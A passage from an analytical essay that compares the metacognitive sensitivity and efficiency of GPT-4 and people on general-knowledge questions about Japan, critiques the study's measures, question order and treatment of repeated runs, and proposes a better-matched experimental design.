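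GPT-4 scored lower than people on both measures, even though its higher accuracy should have helped it, since an ideal observer's scores rise with its d'. On the pooled data, GPT-4 was therefore more accurate than people but had lower metacognitive efficiency, and its ratings were also less useful in absolute terms for finding errors.

The pooled AUROC obscures differences between the three formats, and GPT-4 scored significantly below people in only one of them. The pooled figure is also based on few errors. A typical person got about 20 of the 60 questions wrong, while a typical run of GPT-4 got about nine wrong. GPT-4 probably missed much the same questions in each run. If it had been equally likely to miss any question, its accuracy on 20 questions would have had a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.09 across runs, but the actual figure was 0.03 to 0.05. The 87 runs therefore show precisely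 how GPT-4 rated a small set of mistakes, but give much less information about how it would rate mistakes on other questions.

### The folded X-pattern

Another way to assess confidence is to plot it against how easy the questions are, with one line for right answers and another for wrong ones. In the folded X-pattern, confidence in right answers rises as the questions get easier while confidence in wrong answers falls, so the two lines spread apart like half of an X.

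It may seem strange that people would be less confident in their errors on easy questions. The tilt task shows why this can happen. A strongly tilted patch usually produces evidence far on the correct side of the criterion. To cause an error, noise has to push the evidence all the way across, and it rarely ends up much beyond the criterion. The evidence from a slightly tilted patch starts close to the criterion, so noise can more easily carry it well into the wrong side. In the signal detection model, the average distance from the criterion, in standard deviations, is:

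| d' | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.37 |

An observer who sees a mixture of easy and hard patches, and bases confidence only on this distance, will produce a folded X.

The pattern also appears in some tests of general knowledge. In *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence*, Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs asked 27 untrained people which of two countries had the larger population. The larger the ratio between the two populations, the more confident people were when right and the less confident they were when wrong. So it was reasonable to look for the same pattern in answers to questions about Japan.

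Yoshizawa and colleagues measured how easy a question was from the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing:

ease = (share correct − chance) / (1 − chance)

For example, if 70% of answers to a four-choice question are right, its ease is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.6. A two-choice question with the same share of right answers has an ease of 0.4, because guessing would produce more right answers. The researchers then sorted the questions in each format into four groups, from hardest to easiest.

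People's confidence ratings partly matched the folded X. Their confidence in right answers generally rose as questions got easier, and their confidence in wrong answers tended to be lower. But confidence in wrong answers went up in the easiest group of questions, where the pattern predicts it should be lowest. GPT-4's ratings for right and wrong answers were less clearly separated, and the shape of the lines depended on the format. In their discussion, the researchers describe the pattern as present in people and absent in GPT-4, which overstates how well the human results fit it.

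I wouldn't put much weight on the missing X, because good confidence ratings don't always produce one. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, simulated an ideal observer who also has information about each item's difficulty. Their example is a driver who knows that heavy rain makes the colour of a traffic light harder to see. This driver should be more confident on a clear day, even on the rare occasions when they misread the light. In the simulations, the observer's confidence was higher on easier items for both right and wrong answers, and using the extra information made confidence a better predictor of accuracy. Rausch and Zehetleitner also list six studies of people whose results didn't fit the folded X. Three of these found that confidence in errors rose as the task got easier.

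An agent can also produce the folded X without a separate process for monitoring itself. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* compares three models of confidence, and all three produce the pattern. In the simplest one, the same evidence determines both the answer and the confidence. Artificial neural networks can produce it too. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, people's average confidence in their errors fell from 2.74 in the difficult condition to 2.68 in the easy one. The network models' confidence in their errors also fell, under all seven methods the researchers used to compute it.

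### What the researchers concluded

Yoshizawa and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 lacks robust metacognitive abilities compared with people, or at least that its metacognition works very differently. They suggest that its confidence reflects the structure of its output rather than real monitoring of its own uncertainty. But they caution that the results may be "merely calibration artifacts", since GPT-4 generates its ratings as text in response to a prompt.

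If GPT-4 compressed its ratings into a narrow, high range, this calibration artefact would explain its overconfidence and shallow slope. Ties between the compressed ratings may also explain part of its low type-2 AUROC. But ties can only move the score towards 0.5, so they can't explain why GPT-4 was more confident in its wrong answers than its right ones in one of the formats.

The experiment measured only stated confidence, so the claim about internal monitoring goes beyond the data. GPT-4's token probabilities could be informative in other settings. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. This is evidence of good calibration, but on different questions, so it doesn't show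 whether the same probabilities would have identified GPT-4's errors about Japan.

GPT-4 is also an old model, released in 2023. The researchers collected its answers in December 2025, more than two years after people answered the questions. According to *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), OpenAI has since switched off older versions of GPT-4 for developers, which will make the experiment hard to repeat on the same model. The result is evidence that an AI system can be more accurate than people and worse at judging its own answers, but it doesn't describe current systems.

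Findings on newer models vary. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a type-2 AUROC of about 0.87 for stated confidence. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which covers 33 models, found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better in applied professional subjects than in formal reasoning and natural science. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested 20 models and found no significant evidence that differences in their stated confidence reflected knowledge of their own particular abilities.

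## Why did the answer format change who judged themselves better?

GPT-4's overall deficit in judging its own answers comes mostly from one of the three formats. Yoshizawa and colleagues report these scores for each:

| Format | Type-2 AUROC, people | Type-2 AUROC, GPT-4 | Normalised metacognitive information, people | Normalised metacognitive information, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
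| Four choices | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Open-ended | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

With two choices, GPT-4 scored significantly higher than people on normalised metacognitive information, the researchers' measure of efficiency (p = 0.005), so accuracy and efficiency did not dissociate in this format, at least by that measure. Its AUROC was about the same as theirs. With four choices, GPT-4 scored far lower than people on both measures. On open-ended questions, people scored higher on normalised information (p = 0.009), but their small lead in AUROC was just short of significance (p = 0.059).

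An AUROC of 0.40 is worse than chance. On four-choice questions, GPT-4's average confidence was 99% when it was wrong and 96% when it was right. Someone who checked its least confident answers would have found fewer errors than someone who picked answers at random. In the other formats, its average confidence was also 96% when it was right, but it was lower when it was wrong, at 91% for two-choice questions and 85% for open-ended ones.

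GPT-4's overall AUROC of 0.63 matches the average of its three format scores, so the four-choice result lowers the overall score a lot. Averaged over the other two formats, people and GPT-4 both score 0.755. The overall gap in AUROC therefore comes from 20 four-choice questions, of which GPT-4 got two or three wrong in a typical run.

The paper's text ranks open-ended questions lowest on normalised information, averaged over people and GPT-4, but its table shows them highest for both. The table is more likely to be right, because the separate tests for people and for GPT-4 agree with it.

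### The divisor favours the more accurate agent

GPT-4's lead with two choices comes partly from the formula, which divides the uncertainty that confidence removes by the starting uncertainty. An agent that is 73% correct starts with 0.84 bits of uncertainty, and one that is 88% correct starts with 0.53 bits. If confidence removes 0.10 bits for both, the less accurate agent scores 0.12 and the more accurate one scores 0.19.

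Here are the two quantities for each format. The starting uncertainty follows from average accuracy, and the bits removed are the published averages.

| Format | Starting uncertainty, people | Starting uncertainty, GPT-4 | Bits removed, people | Bits removed, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Four choices | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Open-ended | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

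With two choices, people's ratings removed slightly *more* uncertainty than GPT-4's did, although the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.27). GPT-4 came out ahead only after the division. (Dividing the averages gives 0.19 and 0.25 instead of the published 0.21 and 0.27, because the researchers calculated the score for each person or run before averaging.)

For two-choice questions, Meyen and colleagues propose dividing by the most uncertainty that confidence could remove at a given accuracy, instead of by the starting uncertainty. Confidence removes the most for their agent that either knows an answer for certain or guesses. To get 73% right, this agent would know 46% of the answers and guess 54%. Each guess leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so on average 0.54 bits remain and confidence removes 0.30. To get 87% right, the agent would know 74% and guess 26%, and confidence would again remove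 0.30 bits.

The divisor is therefore almost the same for people and GPT-4, and dividing by it gives scores of roughly 0.53 and 0.47. Because the raw figures were so close, this is best treated as a tie.

A comparison with the ideal observer of signal detection theory favours people more clearly. At people's two-choice accuracy, an ideal observer with no response bias would have a type-2 AUROC of about 0.70, and people scored 0.70. At GPT-4's accuracy, it would have about 0.83, but GPT-4 scored 0.73. This comparison assumes bell-shaped noise, which is doubtful for general knowledge. Whether people or GPT-4 were more efficient with two choices therefore depends on the correction used, and the data don't strongly favour either of them.

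The divisor can't explain the other two formats. It favours GPT-4 there as well, and people still scored higher.

### The formula ignores direction

Normalised metacognitive information also doesn't show whether high confidence goes with right or wrong answers. Dayan points out that swapping the labels "high" and "low" would leave the score unchanged.

Suppose an agent gives 20 answers, two of them wrong, and rates ten with high confidence and ten with low. With 90% correct, the starting uncertainty is 0.469 bits. If both errors are in the low-confidence half:

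- The high-confidence answers are all right, which leaves 0 bits.
- The low-confidence answers are right eight times out of ten, which leaves 0.722 bits.
- The average is 0.361 bits, so confidence has removed 0.108 bits, or 0.23 of the starting uncertainty.

If both errors are in the high-confidence half instead, the two halves swap places in the calculation and the score is still 0.23, but the AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.22. There are 18 × 2 = 36 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, and a tie in confidence counts as half. With the errors in the low half, the right answer has higher confidence in 20 pairs and ties in 16, so the AUROC is 28/36. With the errors in the high half, the right answer has lower confidence in 20 pairs and ties in 16, so the AUROC is 8/36.

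GPT-4's four-choice scores look like a milder version of the second case. Suppose an agent makes two errors in 20 answers. It gives both errors and 14 right answers its top rating, and the other four right answers a lower one. Its AUROC is 0.39 and its normalised information is 0.07, close to GPT-4's averages of 0.40 and 0.09. If GPT-4's runs were similar, its small positive information score would come from rating some right answers lower than its errors. This example is only an illustration and does not reconstruct the actual runs.

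Meyen and colleagues suggest treating information measures as a sign of the "potential for metacognition". An agent that rates its right and wrong answers differently has the information it needs to make good confidence judgements, even if it gives the higher confidence ratings to its wrong answers.

### Random ratings also score above zero

Another problem with mutual information is that, in small samples, ratings unrelated to correctness usually appear to carry some information. In the example with 20 answers, if the agent picks the ten high-confidence answers at random, both errors land in the same half 47% of the time, giving a score of 0.23. Otherwise, each half contains one error and the score is 0. The average score is 0.11, higher than GPT-4's 0.09 with four choices. The AUROC of random ratings averages 0.5, as it should.

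This inflation also tends to favour the more accurate agent. Random ratings would average only 0.05 with five errors in 20 answers, which is closer to how people performed in the choice formats. The difference in inflation could account for a good part of GPT-4's 0.06 lead with two choices.

To correct for this bias, Dayan shuffles the ratings among the answers and measures how much information appears by chance. Meyen and colleagues simulate many datasets from the observed frequencies, use them to estimate the bias, and subtract it, though they warn that no method removes it completely. Yoshizawa and colleagues don't report any such correction.

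### Guessing and retrieval in people

This arithmetic doesn't explain why people's AUROC rose from 0.70 on two-choice questions to 0.81 on open-ended ones. The experiment didn't test the causes, so the explanations here are conjecture, with some support from other studies.

Guessing is the most obvious candidate. Confidence can't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, and guesses succeed more often when there are fewer options.

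To see how large the effect could be, suppose an agent knows 52% of the answers (people's open-ended accuracy) and guesses the rest. It gives the same high rating to every answer it knows and the same low rating to every guess.

| Format | Accuracy | Type-2 AUROC | Type-2 AUROC, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | 76% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Four choices | 64% | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Open-ended | 52% | 1.00 | 0.81 |

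This agent applies the same insight in every format, yet its AUROC rises across formats in the same order as people's. The change in format could therefore produce people's pattern even if their ability to judge themselves stayed the same.

The match is loose, though. Real people got 73% of the four-choice questions right, compared with 64% for this agent, probably because they drew on partial knowledge when they couldn't recall an answer. Other experiments have measured partial knowledge directly. In *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, 25 people chose the right answer 33.7% of the time after failing to recall it, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In *Ecological validity of don't remember and don't know*, people answered questions about news events, first in short-answer form and then with options. They chose correctly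 94% of the time after recalling the answer, 62% after saying they didn't remember it, and 42% after saying they didn't know it. People can evidently distinguish some degrees of not knowing, which a simple split into knowing and guessing leaves out.

The know-or-guess agent also only partly matches people's average confidence. A calibrated agent would rate its guesses at 50%, 25% and 0% in the three formats, and people's confidence in their wrong answers fell in the same order, from 57% to 51% to 36%. But the agent would be most confident in its right answers on open-ended questions, because none of them would be lucky guesses. People were slightly less confident in their right answers on those questions (74%) than in the other two formats (78% and 77%).

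Searching their memory may also help people judge their answers to open-ended questions. If they recall nothing, that is a strong hint that whatever they write will be wrong. Multiple-choice options weaken that hint, because one of them may feel familiar even to someone who couldn't have produced it.

It is less clear how well this cue works. *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition* found that people's average confidence was 62.9 when they had the experience of remembering and 28.2 when they didn't. Average confidence was 50.2 for right answers and 41.3 for wrong ones. So the experience of remembering had a large effect on confidence, but confidence followed correctness only weakly. If retrieval explains why people did better on open-ended questions about Japan, the cue must have been more reliable for those questions.

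### Plausible wrong options and GPT-4's errors

Lucky guesses can't explain GPT-4's four-choice result, because they pull the AUROC towards 0.5 and GPT-4's was below 0.5. Its confidence must have been higher for wrong answers than for many of the right ones.

Tempting wrong options could cause this, and people fall for them as well. *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults* gives the example of Australia's capital, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. Someone whose errors on a test were mostly of this kind could have an AUROC below 0.5, even if they judged their answers to ordinary questions well. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* similarly argues that people should find it harder to recognise their errors on puzzles that trigger a wrong intuition than on general-knowledge questions, where they usually either know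 the answer or don't.

Language models also seem prone to accept plausible answers on topics they know little about. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), researchers had a small model, Qwen3-8B, judge ten candidate answers to each question one at a time, and added up its confidence in them. When at most one answer could be correct, the total should have been no more than 100%, but it was often higher, and it tended to be higher on questions the model had answered wrongly. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of "yes" in the model's output, so its stated confidence might behave differently.

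Answer options can even lead a model to drop an answer it would otherwise have given. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings, includes a question that five models all answered correctly in open-ended form. When given options, four of them chose a wrong answer that was more dramatic than the correct one.

GPT-4 may plausibly, therefore, have missed a few four-choice questions because one wrong option looked especially convincing, and then given those answers 99% confidence, but nobody has shown this. A yes/no question such as "Is Lake Biwa the largest lake in Japan?" also presents a ready-made answer, yet GPT-4 was less confident in its errors on yes/no questions. With so few missed questions, one or two unusual ones might account for the difference. Yoshizawa and colleagues have published their questions and all the responses, so others could check this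 question by question.

Another conjecture is that a model may notice its uncertainty better in one format than in the other. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that uncertainty is spread over the whole sequence of words in a free response, but concentrated on a single choice in multiple choice. If the conjecture is right, format would really affect the model's self-monitoring, but GPT-4's scores don't test this.

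We also can't treat the three formats as three levels of difficulty on one scale. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models twice on six medical cases, with the same patient, image and clinical question, once with options and once in free form. The verdict changed with the format in 16 of the 42 pairs. Ten answers failed with options but passed without them, and six did the reverse. In *LongAudioSpan*, options helped more often than they hurt, with 19% of matched results correct only in multiple choice and 6% only in open-ended form. These studies measured correctness, not confidence, but when the format changes *which* questions an agent misses, it also changes which errors the agent has to detect when judging its confidence.

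### Efficiency in people also depends on the task

People's metacognitive efficiency also varies a great deal across different kinds of task, though the results from Japan might suggest that it is stable and only GPT-4's varies.

In *A hierarchy of metacognitive capacities*, Bavard, McWilliams and colleagues (2025) tested 52 people on memory and perception. In the memory task, participants studied a set of items and later picked the familiar one from a pair. In the perception task, they judged whether an array contained more red or more blue shapes. They rated their confidence on the same sliding scale in both tasks. The M-ratio was 1.17 for memory and 0.69 for perception. Participants were about equally overconfident in both, so a tendency to give higher ratings in one task doesn't explain the difference.

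Differences in accuracy don't seem to explain it either. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Morales, Lau and Fleming, 2018) used the same kinds of words and abstract shapes in both tasks. Participants chose the brighter of two items in the perception task and the one they had studied earlier in the memory task. The researchers adjusted the brightness so that average accuracy was nearly equal, at 77% for perception and 78% for memory. Efficiency was still above the ideal observer's level for memory and below it for perception.

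The largest of these studies also contains a dissociation between tasks. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, gave 181 young adults four two-choice tasks with 40 trials each, all with the same confidence scale:

| Task | Average d' | Rank by M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the numbers in a brief sequence while remembering its letters | 2.58 | Third |
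| Recognising which word went with another | 1.84 | Joint first |
| General knowledge | 1.19 | Joint first |
| Judging which circle has more dots | 0.92 | Fourth |

The participants' d' on the numbers-and-letters task was more than twice their d' on general knowledge, but their M-ratio was lower on the numbers-and-letters task. So the same people can be better at one task but less efficient at judging their answers to it. Similarly, GPT-4 was more accurate than people but had lower metacognitive efficiency when there were four choices.

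It is still unclear why memory does so well. Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that people search harder when they think they know something, so a half-hearted search would both cause errors and be a sign that the answer is probably wrong. They also suggest that the signal detection model may fit memory less well than perception, since remembering can be all-or-nothing. In that case, part of memory's advantage would come from the measure. Meyen and colleagues show how large this effect can be with invented data, in which a participant with 70% accuracy has an M-ratio of 1.8 because many of their ratings fall into a group that is almost always right or a group that is right half the time.

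Even so, people who were more efficient on one task tended to be more efficient on others. Mazancieux and colleagues found a correlation in five of the six pairs of tasks. The highest was 0.69, between general knowledge and dot judgements. In the sixth pair, word memory and dot judgements, the correlation was 0.28, with an interval that just included zero. These estimates came from a statistical model that pools information across participants. When the researchers estimated each person's M-ratio separately, only two of the six correlations were significant, which they attribute to the small number of trials per task.

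The two smaller studies found no significant correlation between metacognitive efficiency in memory and in perception, but they can't rule one out. Bavard and colleagues' interval for the correlation ran from −0.84 to 0.75, and Morales and colleagues tested only 24 people. The evidence favours some shared ability alongside large differences between tasks. Taken at face value, Mazancieux and colleagues' correlations mean that efficiency on one task accounts for 8% to 48% of the variation in efficiency on another.

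## What makes a comparison between people and an AI a matched one?

Metacognitive efficiency varies so much from task to task that a comparison between people and an AI system is fair only if both do the same task. In Yoshizawa and colleagues' study, people and GPT-4 did the same task, with the same questions, answer options and confidence scale. But the same question can be hard for one and easy for the other, and this alone can change how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

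### Items, performance and difficulty

Researchers can match two agents on the items they answer, on their overall performance (accuracy or d'), or on difficulty, meaning each agent's chance of getting a particular item right.

| Matching on | Explanation it rules out | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Items | One agent had an easier topic or less tempting wrong options | How many items each agent gets right, and which ones |
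| Performance | One agent's ratings look better only because it got more answers right | Whether the score comes from items of middling difficulty or from a mix of easy and impossible ones |
| Difficulty | One agent's ratings look better only because its items varied more in difficulty | The items themselves, if each agent needs its own set |

Two agents can be equally accurate even when the difficulty of their trials differs. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) gives an extreme example, a two-choice task in which half the patches are invisible and half are obvious. An observer gets 50% of the invisible patches and 100% of the obvious ones right, for 75% overall. If the observer gives every obvious patch high confidence and every invisible one low confidence, the type-2 AUROC is 0.83. An ideal observer who gets 75% on patches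 that are all equally faint can only reach about 0.71. The first observer needs no special insight to do better, because anyone can tell an obvious patch from an invisible one.

A comparison can rarely match people and an AI on everything at once. If a person and a language model know different things, few questions will be equally hard for both, so matching on difficulty usually means giving them different questions.

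### How psychologists equalise performance

In perception experiments, a program called a staircase adjusts the difficulty while the person works. A common version makes the task harder after two right answers in a row and easier after each wrong one. The difficulty settles where it is equally likely to go up or down. If p is the chance of a right answer, that happens when p² = 0.5, so p is about 0.71. Someone with sharp eyesight ends up judging fainter patches than someone with poor eyesight, and both get about 71% right.

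When people and the AI perform equally well, comparing their metacognition doesn't require a formula to correct for differences in performance. This is an advantage even over the M-ratio, which *Measuring metacognitive performance* describes as still slightly dependent on type-1 performance. With a large sample, researchers could mistake the effect of that slight dependence for a real difference in metacognition.

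Memory tasks are harder to adjust while participants are doing them. To compare memory with perception, Morales and colleagues first ran pilot studies with 177 people, which led them to expect about 71% correct when participants remembered abstract shapes and 83% when they remembered words. They then adjusted the brightness task for each participant, separately for shapes and words, to aim for the same scores. Participants used the same four-point confidence scale in both tasks, and the order of the tasks varied between participants.

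This matched average performance, but not necessarily how much difficulty varied between items. Some words are much easier to remember than others, while the program changed the brightness only in small steps. Memory's higher efficiency in that study may therefore come partly from a wider mix of easy and hard items.

### How much mixing inflates the scores

A staircase also mixes difficulties, because it keeps changing the task. Rahnev and Fleming measured the effect by reanalysing data from 31 people who had judged which of two displays contained a higher-contrast patch. Each person completed 500 trials, with a staircase running throughout. The researchers scored confidence once on all the trials and once on only those at the contrast that person had seen most often, an average of about 122 trials per person.

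The two sets of trials had similar d' values, but the M-ratio was 0.18 higher and the type-2 AUROC 0.034 higher when all the contrasts were included. Three other measures also rose, and equalising the number of trials made little difference. The M-ratio may also rise because changes in contrast act like extra noise in the evidence, which lowers d' proportionally more than meta-d' if confidence ratings are already noisy. In a correction to the paper, Rahnev and Fleming clarified that this effect helps explain the rise in efficiency scores but not in sensitivity scores.

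The inflation was larger for people whose staircase had varied more (a correlation of 0.42 for the M-ratio), so it may not cancel out in a comparison. *Measuring metacognitive performance* gives the example of patients whose concentration fluctuates more than healthy people's, which would make their staircase vary more.

This inflation is unlikely to overturn the result of the lesion study described earlier, which also used a staircase. The prefrontal patients' M-ratio was 0.42 below the healthy group's, more than twice the average inflation found here. If the patients' performance fluctuated more, the staircase would have made the gap look smaller than it was.

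Rahnev and Fleming recommend using one level of difficulty, or scoring each level separately and averaging the results.

### How well the questions about Japan matched people and GPT-4

Yoshizawa and colleagues matched the items but not performance, since GPT-4 was more accurate in every format. Difficulty also varied between questions, with the share of correct answers ranging from almost 0% to almost 100%. The researchers present this range as a strength, and it does help test whether confidence follows difficulty, but it can also inflate sensitivity. Different questions were hard for people and for GPT-4, so the inflation may have been larger for one than for the other.

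Comparing GPT-4 with the highest-scoring participants would be one way to match performance without changing the questions. If people's scores roughly follow a bell curve, about nine of the 87 participants equaled or beat GPT-4's average score on the two-choice questions, about nine on the four-choice questions, and about three on the open-ended ones. These groups are small, and some of their members will have scored well by luck, but the comparison would show whether GPT-4's four-choice ratings are also worse than those of people who made equally few errors.

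The order of the questions is a more serious problem. The researchers asked about the same 20 facts in all three formats, and everyone answered the open-ended questions first, then the two-choice ones, then the four-choice ones. Someone who couldn't name Japan's largest lake would next read "Is Lake Biwa the largest lake in Japan?" and later see Lake Biwa among four options. Earlier questions could therefore give people hints for later ones, or raise their confidence in an answer by making it feel familiar. GPT-4 had no such help because each request to it was independent.

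For people, then, any difference between formats mixes the effect of the format with the effects of order, practice and tiredness. People may have got more four-choice questions right than an agent that either knows the answer or guesses because they had partial knowledge, or because they had already thought about the same fact twice.

Varying the order would spread these effects evenly over the formats. Showing each person each fact in only one format would be even better, because it would prevent hints altogether.

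People answered in September and October 2023, more than two years before GPT-4 did. The questions covered geography, culture, nature and history, where few answers change in two years, so the gap probably had little effect on scoring. It matters more for identifying which model was tested, because the researchers requested "gpt-4", a general name that a provider can redirect to a different version. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites evidence that GPT-4's performance on several benchmarks changed substantially between its March and June 2023 versions, and recommends recording the exact version and the date.

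GPT-4's high confidence in its errors, at least, doesn't seem to depend on the date, since Yoshizawa and colleagues already noticed it in their 2024 preliminary report.

### Why 87 runs are not 87 individuals

In their statistical tests, Yoshizawa and colleagues treated each of GPT-4's 87 runs as a participant, although the runs differed only by chance. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, explains that fresh runs may be independent draws from one model's possible outputs, but are not independent in the way different people are. Treating them as participants makes the sample look larger and the results more precise than they are. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which an earlier study found that GPT-3.5 gave the same response every time. With no variation between runs, it was impossible to calculate an effect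 size, and more runs would not have helped.

GPT-4's accuracy on the questions about Japan did vary, but so little that it probably missed much the same ones in each run, as noted earlier. For the four-choice questions, the published accuracy (0.88) and its standard deviation across runs (0.03) let us estimate how often GPT-4 repeated an error. Let q be the share of runs in which it missed a given question:

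- Adding up q over the 20 questions gives the average number of errors per run, which is 0.12 × 20 = 2.4.
- Adding up q(1 − q) gives the variance in the number of errors, which is (0.03 × 20)² = 0.36.
- The difference, 2.04, is the sum of q², and 2.04 / 2.4 is 0.85.

So when GPT-4 got a four-choice question wrong, it was typically a question that it missed in about 85% of its runs. If its errors had fallen on questions at random, the figure would have been 12%. For example, two questions missed in every run and two more missed in one run out of five would give the same accuracy and standard deviation.

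Yoshizawa and colleagues don't report this calculation. It uses their rounded averages, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 80% to 90%, and it assumes that missing one question in a run doesn't make missing another more likely.

GPT-4's four-choice AUROC of 0.40 therefore depends mostly on a few questions. The paper reports a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁵² for the difference between GPT-4 and people in this format. That is strong evidence that GPT-4 would do worse than these people if everyone answered the same 20 questions again, but very little evidence about other questions. With two errors in 20 answers, confidence ratings unrelated to correctness would produce AUROCs that average 0.5, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.15 to 0.22 depending on how many ratings were tied. A score of 0.40 is less than one standard deviation below 0.5, so we can't conclude that GPT-4's confidence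 would be worse than chance on a new set of four-choice questions.

A simple alternative is to treat GPT-4 as one more participant. Its AUROC would then be within about a quarter of a standard deviation of the average person's for two-choice and open-ended questions, but almost three standard deviations below it for four-choice questions.

Under Lin's workflow, researchers who test only a few models should describe those models without generalising to others, and should base any wider conclusion on a large set of questions drawn from a defined population. If people and the model answer the same questions, researchers can analyse the difference between them on each question.

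### The same confidence scale may not work equally well for both

Steyvers and Peters suggest that studies disagree about how well language models' confidence reflects their accuracy partly because researchers measure confidence in different ways. Even when researchers ask for a number, their choice of scale affects the result.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer multiple-choice knowledge questions, maths problems and questions about common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For every model, three values accounted for between 78% and 92% of the ratings. Almost all the ratings were multiples of five, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

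The researchers then changed the scale. These are the scores for the models with the highest and lowest M-ratio on the standard scale:

| Scale | GPT-5.2, meta-d' | GPT-5.2, M-ratio | Qwen3-30B, meta-d' | Qwen3-30B, M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.68 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| 0–20 | 1.92 | 0.95 | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| 0–100 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| 60–100 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

For all six models, the 0–20 scale gave the best results, and the 60–100 scale gave worse results than 0–100. Accuracy stayed about the same across the scales that start at 0, so the differences between those scales come from the ratings. On the 60–100 scale, the models kept their ratings close to the top instead of spreading them over the new range.

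The size of these effects is less certain. Dai and Wang calculated d' from the models' confidence ratings, whereas the standard method uses the answers, so their M-ratios aren't comparable with those from studies of people. They also converted every scale to run from 0 to 1 and counted ratings above 0.9 (or, in a second analysis, 0.95) as high confidence. A rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, so the same rating can count as high on one and low on the other. This conversion may have caused some of the drop on the 60–100 scale, but it doesn't affect the clustering on a few round numbers.

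Dai and Wang cite research suggesting that people give the best ratings on scales with five to seven options, though they didn't test people themselves. Their best scale for models has 21 options. Giving people and models the same scale could therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

Under Lin's workflow, which is stricter, researchers should show that a given rating reflects the same underlying level in people and models before comparing their scores. This is essential for comparing average confidence but matters less for the type-2 AUROC, which depends only on the order of the ratings. A scale that leads one agent to give many more tied ratings than the other would still distort the AUROC comparison.

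### A well-matched experiment

A better comparison between people and AI systems could look like this:

- **Task:** Use two-choice questions with adjustable difficulty, such as which of two towns has the larger population, where a smaller difference makes the question harder. Two choices also allow a standard M-ratio.
- **Questions:** Give everyone one shared set, plus a second set adjusted so that each agent gets about 75% right at a nearly constant difficulty. Choose the second set using separate pilot data. At 75% correct, 400 questions produce about 100 errors, enough to estimate one agent's type-2 AUROC with a standard error of about 0.03.
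- **Order:** Ask about each fact only once, in a random order, and vary the position of the right answer.
- **Confidence:** Ask for it in the same words, and have every agent use both a short scale and a 0–20 scale on different questions. Report how many ratings are tied.
- **Models:** Test several, in the same weeks as the people, with more than one wording of the prompt. Record the exact version and the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) found that changing the temperature altered accuracy in three of four models without changing how well confidence tracked correctness, while in the fourth it changed both.
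- **Analysis:** Average repeated runs into one result per model, and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between questions and between people. Report d', the type-2 AUROC and the M-ratio separately for each set of questions.

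## Do other comparisons of people and AI find the same gap?

Other comparisons don't consistently find the gap that GPT-4 showed on questions about Japan. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of comparisons, in which people and chatbots did the same five tasks and rated their confidence in every answer. The chatbots matched or beat people more often than they fell behind, but the result varied with the task, the model and the averaging method.

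### Five tasks

- **Football:** Predict the winner of every game in the last ten weeks of the 2023–24 season of the NFL, the American professional league.
- **Oscars:** On the day before the 2024 ceremony, pick the winner in nine categories with five nominees each.
- **Pictionary:** Name what each of 20 quick sketches depicts.
- **Trivia:** Say whether the answer to each of 22 questions is above or below a given number. One question asked how many baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season.
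- **University:** Answer 30 two-choice questions about one unnamed university, such as whether the women's or the men's basketball team had the higher grades. The answers were not public, so nobody could look them up.

The researchers recruited people online and paid a small bonus for each right answer. They entered the tasks into the chatbots by hand, using the versions that were free at the time.

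| Task | Who | Sample | Accuracy | Type-2 AUROC, all answers pooled | Type-2 AUROC, average per person or run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | People | 502 | 61% | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 9 runs | 66% | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| | Bard | 10 runs | 57% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Oscars | People | 106 | 41% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 15 runs | 58% | 0.75 | 0.79 |
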